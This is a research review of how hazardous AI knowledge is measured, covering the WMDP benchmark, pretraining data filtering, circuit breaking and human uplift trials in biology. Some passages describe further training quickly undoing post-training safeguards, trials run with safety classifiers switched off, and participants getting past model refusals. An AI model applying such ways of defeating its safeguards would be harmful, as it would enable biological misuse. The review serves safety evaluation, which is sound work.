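### WMDP and the comparison with guessing

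The best-known test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It is a proxy because its writers left out truly sensitive information and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The stated goal for a method that removes hazardous knowledge is to lower a model's accuracy on these questions while preserving it on general tests. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they do not infer that a high-scoring model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

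A low score can indicate missing knowledge, but that depends on what lowered it. The removal method published with the benchmark disrupts the model's internal activations when it reads hazardous text and keeps them near their original values for harmless text. A model altered this way will fail the questions whether or not its parameters still contain the answers. Li and colleagues tried to recover the answers with probes and adversarial prompts and could not. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo safeguards added after training. This suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model.

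WMDP has no reference model trained without the subject, so nobody knows what score such a model would get. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify it as a test of suppression rather than unlearning.

Even the guessing rate is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option answers 46 per cent of the biology questions correctly, so a model that had learned this shortcut would appear to have considerable knowledge of biology even if it had none. To prevent this, they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options.

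### Deep Ignorance: filtered models with a counterpart

O'Brien and colleagues used these tests on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch with and without text about hazardous biology. Their filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model extracted from about 15,000 relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stay in the data. The stricter version of the filter discards the rest, while the milder version sends them to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which keeps those it classifies as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation for training.

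The term list removes far more than necessary. In a test on mixed documents, it flagged 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them from higher-quality text, and varied the filter between the two phases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 25 per cent on both sets of hazard questions.

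| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Term list | Term list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Term list and classifier | Term list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
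| Term list and classifier | Term list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

The filtered models do no better than guessing when they rate answers separately, but they score 9 to 12 points above chance on multiple choice. Those points may come from leftover knowledge or from skill at eliminating implausible options, and we can't tell which from the scores. Comparing the filtered models with their unfiltered counterpart is more informative, because the counterpart had the same opportunity to learn such skills. In that comparison, filtering lowered scores by 6 to 9 points on multiple choice and by 10 to 12 points on the harder version.

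The counterpart had only moderate knowledge, because the researchers stopped training once it reached about 50 per cent on the public biology questions. The gap between the two models might be much larger if they were more capable. The match between them is also imperfect, because the researchers replaced the discarded documents with repeated or substitute text to keep the amount of training equal. On one general test, the five models' scores ranged from 47 to 54 per cent, so differences of a few points need not reflect hazardous knowledge.

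### Durability compared with later safeguards

The study's main alternative to filtering was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces the usual internal activations. Models with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice hazard questions. They did better by WMDP's stated goal, although their training data had included all the hazardous text.

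Further training reversed this ranking. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on harmless, unrelated text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers concede that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good hazardous text to be harder to obtain than computing power. They got the best protection by combining filtering with circuit breaking, partly because a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt.

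Slow relearning can have causes other than ignorance, so it does not prove that a model has no hidden knowledge to recover. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can give identical outputs at release and still relearn at very different speeds. In its experiments with the released Deep Ignorance models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, with the unfiltered model relearning more slowly although nobody had removed anything from its training data. These experiments are enough to show that slow relearning can have other causes, but they do not show that the advantage would disappear over 10,000 steps, because they used three runs per condition and far less further training than the original study.

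Suppose a developer draws a set of hazardous documents at random, discards all of them and trains a model on independently drawn safe text. Rosati and colleagues also prove that the *mutual information* between the finished model and the discarded set is then zero, meaning that the model reveals nothing about which hazardous documents were in the set. The model may still be able to do the hazardous task, because skills learned from the safe text can transfer to it. A model can therefore have a hazardous capability even if it exactly matches the baseline "trained without these documents".

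### Protein models with nested filters

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how the width of a filter changes the result. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the ones around them. The researchers trained 23 such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Apart from size, the models differed in which of these sets the researchers removed:

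| Removed from the training data | Sequences removed | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Each set contains all the sets below it, so moving up the table makes the baseline stricter. The next table shows the results at each size. "Error" is the average surprisal, in nats, of the correct amino acid in viral proteins that no model had trained on. An increase of 0.1 means the model gives the correct amino acid about 10 per cent less probability. The last column covers a different task, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. It shows how much the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements changed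 when the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data.

| Parameters | Added error without viral proteins | Further error without their relatives | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | under 0.001 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | under 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

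Filtering hardly affected performance on non-viral proteins, where the error stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every model size. The changes in correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models.

At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 and the widest raised it by 0.161, although the widest removed 42 times as many sequences. Both filters removed every protein from viruses that infect humans. Most of these proteins come from viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, and on those the error was 0.098 higher with the widest filter than with the narrowest. The model trained with the narrowest filter had presumably learned something about them from other viruses or from related proteins. None of the four filtered models saw proteins from human-infecting viruses, but they differ in how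 well they handle such proteins.

The averages also hide large differences between viral families. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, one family accounted for about 78 per cent of the added error among the families with enough test data. A regulator concerned about another family would learn little from the average.

Filtered and unfiltered models both improve with size, but the gap between them widens because the unfiltered ones improve faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in those trained without viral proteins. The largest filtered model predicted viral mutations better than the smallest unfiltered one. A developer who reported only the gap would make the filter appear more effective as models grew, even though the filtered models were also getting better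 at the task it was meant to limit.

Further training on the removed material restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. This took modest resources, though larger models needed more. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and suggest also controlling access to the models or to the relevant data. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they tested how well the models predict protein properties, which does not directly measure the ability to cause harm.

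### Evo 2: a filtered model without a counterpart

The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its abilities by training it on excluded genomes. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is unclear what the filter achieved or how much of its effect the later training reversed.

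A filtered model's scores before and after further training are not enough to tell how much ability the filter removed or how much the training restored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores 40 on a test of viral genomes and 55 after further training. If an unfiltered counterpart would have scored 42, the filter removed only 2 points, and most of the 15-point improvement was new ability. If the counterpart would have scored 80, the filter removed 40 points, and the further training restored less than half of them.

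A counterpart costs as much to train as the model itself, so a developer might train a small pair of models and assume that a large pair would differ by the same amount. The protein study shows why this is risky. Its pair with 8 million parameters differed by 0.006, which would suggest that the filter has almost no effect, but its pair with 3 billion differed by 0.173. Training several pairs of increasing size would at least show the trend.

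### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. GPT-2 picked up basic French from the few French words in some of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue for filtering individual tokens. They chose medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the method, the model read these tokens but was not trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

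Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one. Their largest model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For a model with whole documents removed, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

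These results depend on the quality of the labels. The classifier disagreed with the researchers' own reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more of its other abilities. The classifier also selects text that contains medical knowledge, whereas the developer wants to remove any text that improves medical ability, some of which may not look medical.

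### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach is to train on the restricted text but try to confine what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small block of parameters to every layer for each restricted subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology blocks but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. If the developer deletes those blocks, the model should resemble one trained on data without virology. A developer can therefore offer several versions of the model after a single training run.

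The baseline here is a model trained on filtered data, and the researchers trained such models for comparison. In tests with 800-million-parameter models and four restricted subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), the models without the blocks closely matched the filtered ones. Models without the blocks also stayed close to a filtered model at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

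The ranking changed when the researchers hid half of the labels. They measured how much of its training the full-data model needed to predict the restricted text as well as the model produced by each method. The figure was 85 per cent for filtering and 60 per cent for removable blocks. Filtering did worse because the unlabelled half of the restricted text stayed in the data, so the filtered model still learned about the subject. Roland and colleagues believe that, with the blocks, most of what the model learned from unlabelled text went into the block that already specialised in the subject.

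Sixty per cent may seem high for a subject the model is not supposed to know. The explanation offered is that most of small models' improvement on any text comes from learning language in general, which they can do equally well from permitted text. The figure is not comparable with Rathi and Radford's one seven-thousandth, because Roland and colleagues compare stages of one training run, whereas Rathi and Radford compare separately trained models of different sizes.

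*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage over filtering when labels contain errors. Its analysis of the training updates found that unlabelled examples of the restricted material mostly changed the parameters set aside for that material. *DETER* (2026) adds active suppression during training to an ordinary document filter, on the reasoning that even a refined filter only estimates what the final model will learn from the remaining text. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, this combination made medical knowledge substantially harder to teach afterwards than filtering alone did.

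### Facts inferred from permitted data

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough evidence for a model to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without the distances in its prompt. It made similar inferences in several other tasks, but unreliably, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex patterns.

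*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a related ability in OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). After learning descriptions of fictitious chatbots, the model could use them to infer which chatbot had written certain replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. Both studies tested inference from simple facts and hints that the researchers had constructed, which is far from reconstructing a hazardous procedure from textbooks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a realistic filter has approved.

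If larger models infer more, this counteracts the trend in the filtering experiments, where the gap widened with size. Rathi and Radford think filtering could become less effective again at some point, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the results cannot rule this out for the largest models.

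Image generators provide a clearer case of unwanted output from permitted data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained on no unsafe images, as judged by an automatic filter, still produced some. For models trained on real web photographs, the rate of unsafe output was 23.1 per cent. Later training on only safe images raised the rate, whatever the original data had contained. One likely reason is that a model can combine ordinary elements into an unsafe picture. For text, O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no such knowledge.

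### Deciding where a subject ends

A filter needs a rule for what counts as part of its subject, just as a request to forget Stephen King does. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making must lose only detailed instructions or also the chemistry behind them. In cybersecurity, much the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether filtering can remove what helps attackers and keep what helps defenders. O'Brien and colleagues avoided setting their own rule by adopting WMDP's biology questions as their target. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it leaves the decision to the benchmark's writers.

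Biologists maintain an official classification of viruses, but the boundary of viral proteins as a subject still depends on whether close relatives count. When Maiwald and colleagues included relatives, defined as proteins at least 30 per cent identical to a viral one, they had to remove more than five times as many sequences, and the added error in the largest model rose by half. A different threshold would have produced a different baseline. Someone who reads that a model "never saw" a subject therefore needs to know the filtering rule and how much data it removed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers' published descriptions of their models often omit the amount.

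## Uplift trials: the person without the model

Uplift trials estimate how much a model helps a person who might misuse it, whereas filtering experiments measure what training data contributes to the model. In an uplift trial, some people work on a task with the model, and a control arm works on the same task without it. The arms differ only in the resources people can use.

### How a control arm estimates the baseline

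Let Y₁ be the score a participant would get with the model and Y₀ the score the same participant would get without it. The uplift for that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both scores under the same conditions, because a person who has done the task once has learned from it. A randomised trial therefore lets chance decide who gets the model. Ability and motivation then have no systematic influence on the choice, so the control arm's average estimates what the other arm would have scored without the model:

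estimated uplift = average score with the model − average score in the control arm

This baseline requires no retraining and no knowledge of the training data, so an evaluator can use it even for a model whose developer keeps the data secret. But the estimate applies to the people, tools and time limit in the trial. If the control arm gets a better search engine, the uplift may shrink even though the model is the same.

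Most trials let the control arm use the internet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, justifies this by saying that a model's usefulness should be compared with that of the most easily accessible alternative.

Two trials from early 2024 established the pattern of comparing people who have only the internet with people who also have a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research institute RAND, tested two models by having people plan a hypothetical attack. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was significant. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised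 accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The trials also differed in which model they tested. OpenAI provided a research version that refused less often, whereas RAND's participants used public versions and struggled with refusals. RAND's result therefore partly reflects how well the safeguards worked, and someone who could get around them might have benefited more.

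### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Planning an attack is much easier than carrying out the laboratory work. The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology.

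The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, using harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

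The trial randomly assigned 76 people to the internet arm and 77 to the model arm. Both arms could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post in them. The model arm also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block hazardous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm each participant was in. All participants took the same four-hour course on language models before randomisation, although the paper describes the intervention as models plus training. The difference between the arms therefore reflects access to models among people who have had some instruction.

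The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model arm completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet arm (6.6 per cent). The table shows the model arm's success rate relative to the internet arm's, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of success rates |
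|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

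None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest to significance is growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result is still fairly weak evidence, because the researchers tested four secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. With four independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 per cent.

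Measures of partial progress favoured the models more consistently. The model arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical analysis of how far people got put the probability that the models helped at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. It estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

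The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete this work in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. The interval for the primary outcome includes an increase of 6.9 percentage points, which would more than double the internet arm's success rate.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found large effects in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month. They gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems from eight tests, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. Participants in one condition could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. Those in the other condition could use the internet but not AI.

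Only part of the study was a conventional randomised trial. For the longer coding tasks, the researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to one of the conditions, and most did a single task. Ten others, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the remaining questions over two months. They alternated between the conditions from one task to the next, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. But ten people are too few to show much about how uplift varies across the population.

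Overall, models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The table gives average percentage scores on some of the tests.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| One coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 | not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | not reported |

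In the Long-Form Virology task, participants in both conditions received the scientific paper that the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect this explains the lack of uplift, since a model could no longer help by finding the right source. If so, giving the control arm a single document was enough to remove a large effect. But the task is an imperfect test of this idea, because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version.

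Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90 on most of these tests. Novices with and without models had the same time limits, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem.

### Why the two studies point different ways

A model can often complete a computer-based task by itself. On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who used models, so a participant could have done well by copying its answers. But in the laboratory, someone still has to handle the cells and notice when they look unhealthy. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe.

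Novices may also fail to notice a model's mistakes. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences or materials. Participants in the model arm submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Neither prior experience with language models nor how much a participant used them predicted success at growing cells.

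The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the laboratory trial's intervals are wide enough to include substantial benefits and its measures of partial progress lean in the same direction as the computer study. Together, the studies suggest that mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers to difficult questions but improved their practical work much less. A developer can't infer laboratory uplift from the computer tests alone, and a weak laboratory result doesn't show that a model's advice is useless to someone who already has the practical skills.

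### Trials by a model developer

Developers need evidence before they release a model, so their own trials are usually smaller and shorter. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

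According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model concluded that the company could not rule out enough uplift to require those safeguards. This requires less proof than showing that the model is dangerous. It suits a small trial because uncertainty then leads to more protection.

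Anthropic's trials in 2026 also included people with doctorates. In April, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had no weapons expertise. The biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders checked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average number of critical errors |
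|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The control group was six biologists with only the internet, and their protocols were significantly worse than those written with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The older Opus 4.5 appears to have helped more than Opus 4.6, but participants in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Each group also had only ten people, so the difference could be due to chance.

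The same system card calls another exercise an uplift trial but describes no control arm for it. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophe, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped them. This judgement still depends on a counterfactual baseline, which the experts have to imagine. An expert who underestimates what the biologists could have found on their own will overestimate the uplift.

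By September 2026, Anthropic reserved the option to skip uplift trials for models that did not advance the frontier. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it described an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and one generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But every team had the model, so we can't tell how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been without it, or how much of the gap it closed.

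### AI inside the control arm

A control arm is meant to show what people achieve without AI, but ordinary search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. The laboratory trial used firewalls on its devices and network to block these answers, along with all known AI tools. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use a search setting that omits AI-written answers. If a trial leaves the answers in, it measures what a chatbot adds to a search engine that already contains AI. That may be closer to everyday life, but the result can't be compared with one from a trial that blocked them.

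Control participants may also use a model in secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of people succeed at a task without a model and 30 per cent succeed with one. If a quarter of the control arm uses a model anyway, its success rate becomes

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%

The measured difference is then 15 points instead of 20, and the ratio is 2 instead of 3. Such contamination makes a helpful model look less helpful than it is, so a developer making a safety claim can't treat it as harmless noise.

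In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, each in at most a quarter of the sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusions. Self-reports may miss some cases, and participants spent most of each day outside the laboratory, where the trial could forbid AI-assisted study but not block it. Control participants may also have become more tempted to use AI, because their belief that models would have helped them rose significantly between the second and eighth weeks.

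Zhang and colleagues recorded every model query on their own platform but could not rule out the use of other services. They consider cheating unlikely because most participants in the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. This is reasonable, though the lack of a bonus may also have made participants try less hard in both conditions.

### Who takes part, with what help and for how long

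Extra time can widen or narrow the gap between the arms. In the computer study, scores with models improved over time on most tests, while scores without them hardly changed, so stopping early would have made the uplift look smaller. In the laboratory, half of the model arm had succeeded at growing cells by day 31 and half of the internet arm by day 45, so some of the models' benefit was speed. A longer trial gives the control arm time to catch up, while a shorter one may record people who were only slower as having failed.

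Experts and novices also differ in how they benefit. A novice has more to learn, but an expert can ask better questions and is more likely to notice errors. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, accuracy increased more for biologists than for students, although the uncertainty was considerable. Reviewers of Claude Mythos Preview reported that it helped most in areas where they knew least. One noted that they might have this impression partly because people miss mistakes outside their own field. The average benefit for novices therefore can't be used as the average for experts, and neither average describes a team that includes both.

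Training in using models could matter too, since novices often did worse than the models they were using. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who followed the models' suggestions more closely tended to score better, while many spent effort checking answers they were poorly placed to judge. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. A trial with ordinary users estimates what ordinary users would gain, but a determined attacker might practise for months, so the laboratory trial's researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

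The safeguards on the tested model matter for the same reason. Developers often remove them for a trial to learn what an attacker could do after bypassing them, even though the public will get a more restricted product. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, one of which, Claude Fable 5, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology. A trial of the form without those safeguards does not measure the uplift from Claude Fable 5. The difference may sometimes be small. In the computer study, 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards.

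### Ratio or difference

The computer study's headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose less, about 3.5-fold.

The next table shows two results from the February 2026 studies in each of these ways. The odds ratio for growing cells is calculated from the numbers of people who succeeded.

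| Result | Without models | With models | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the computer study | about 5% | over 17% | about 12 points | about 3.5 | 4.16 |
| Success at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 1.79 |

The differences are nearly the same, but the ratio in the computer study is almost three times the other, so someone who compared only the ratios would conclude that the models had far more effect there. Neither row shows the greater danger, because one study counts correct answers and the other counts successful people.

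A ratio also has a maximum that depends on the control arm's success rate. If 55.3 per cent of people succeed without a model, even a perfect model can raise the success rate only 1.81-fold. If 5 per cent succeed, the maximum is 20-fold. An easy task can therefore never produce a high ratio, which matters when a company defines its safety threshold as a ratio.

Whether the difference or the ratio is more useful depends on the purpose. If 1,000 people attempt something harmful, a rise from 1 to 3 per cent and a rise from 40 to 42 per cent both mean 20 more successes, which the difference shows but the ratio does not. A ratio may be easier to apply to another group with a different starting rate, but only if the model's effect is roughly proportional in both groups. Reporting the success rate in each arm lets readers calculate either measure.

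### What a small trial cannot exclude

A trial's *power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. The laboratory trial's researchers expected about 19 per cent of the internet arm and 40 per cent of the model arm to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per arm would have given 90 per cent power to detect a difference that large. Independent forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent, which was also too optimistic.

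Because so few people succeeded, the trial had much less statistical power than planned. If models doubled the odds of success, the completion rate would rise from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent. The researchers calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an increase of that size. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 90 per cent would require roughly 440 people in each arm.

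Most trials are far smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a standard exercise with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and others with only the internet. Even if four out of five people succeeded with the model and one out of five without it, a trial of this size would not show a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the model about 10 per cent of the time.

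The trial with six control participants in the Mythos Preview study shows that small trials can detect very large effects. But their estimates are imprecise, and those that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, because in a small trial only a large observed gap can be significant. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that uplift is small, since a trial with too few participants will usually find none whether or not the model helps. A developer who wants to show that uplift is small should choose the largest acceptable uplift in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

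Larger trials take longer, and models change in the meantime. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* has since found that this newer OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests. These scores don't establish how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory, but they are a reason not to assume that the 2025 estimate still holds.

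### The disappearing AI-free control arm

Anthropic argued for the internet as a baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative. For many people, that alternative now includes a language model. Sidoti and McClain of the Pew Research Center reported in June 2025 that 34 per cent of US adults had already used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. Fewer people therefore still work like the participants in a control arm without AI.

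Blocking participants' access to AI for a few hours does not recreate the conditions that existed before chatbots. A participant who normally asks a chatbot may be out of practice at searching the scientific literature and do worse than a similar person would have done in 2022. The trial would then overstate uplift relative to 2022. Other participants may already have learned some biology from a chatbot, which would improve the control arm's results and lead the trial to understate uplift. Web pages written with AI raise the same problem, and no firewall can reliably remove them. The Mythos Preview system card says that Anthropic measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but a control arm recruited in 2026 can only approximate that baseline.

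It may also become hard to find a task that people will attempt without AI. In the crop disease exercise, seven of the nine participants who gave a rating considered the task impossible without the model. If nearly everyone in the control arm scores zero, the trial can still estimate the difference between the arms' scores, but their ratio becomes unstable or undefined. Making the task easier would solve this, but the results would then apply to easier work than the harm requires.

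An older model can replace the AI-free arm. This is easier to organise and closer to how people now work, but it measures only the improvement from one model to the next. The virology trial of Mythos Preview had both an internet-only arm and an arm with Opus 4.6, so the new model's uplift could be estimated against each. Adding a third arm requires more participants, or smaller groups if the total stays the same.

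## Company safety frameworks: the world without this model

An uplift trial can compare a new model with the internet alone or with last year's model, and the choice can greatly change the result. AI companies face the same choice when they decide how much protection a new model needs. They set out their rules in *safety frameworks*, voluntary policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. GovAI counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

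### Marginal risk and absolute risk

Let R(W) be the expected harm in a state of the world W. If B is the baseline and M is a new model, then

marginal risk of M = R(B with M) − R(B)

and the *absolute* risk is R(B with M). GovAI considers marginal risk easier to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. A trial can show that novices do better with a model even if nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack.

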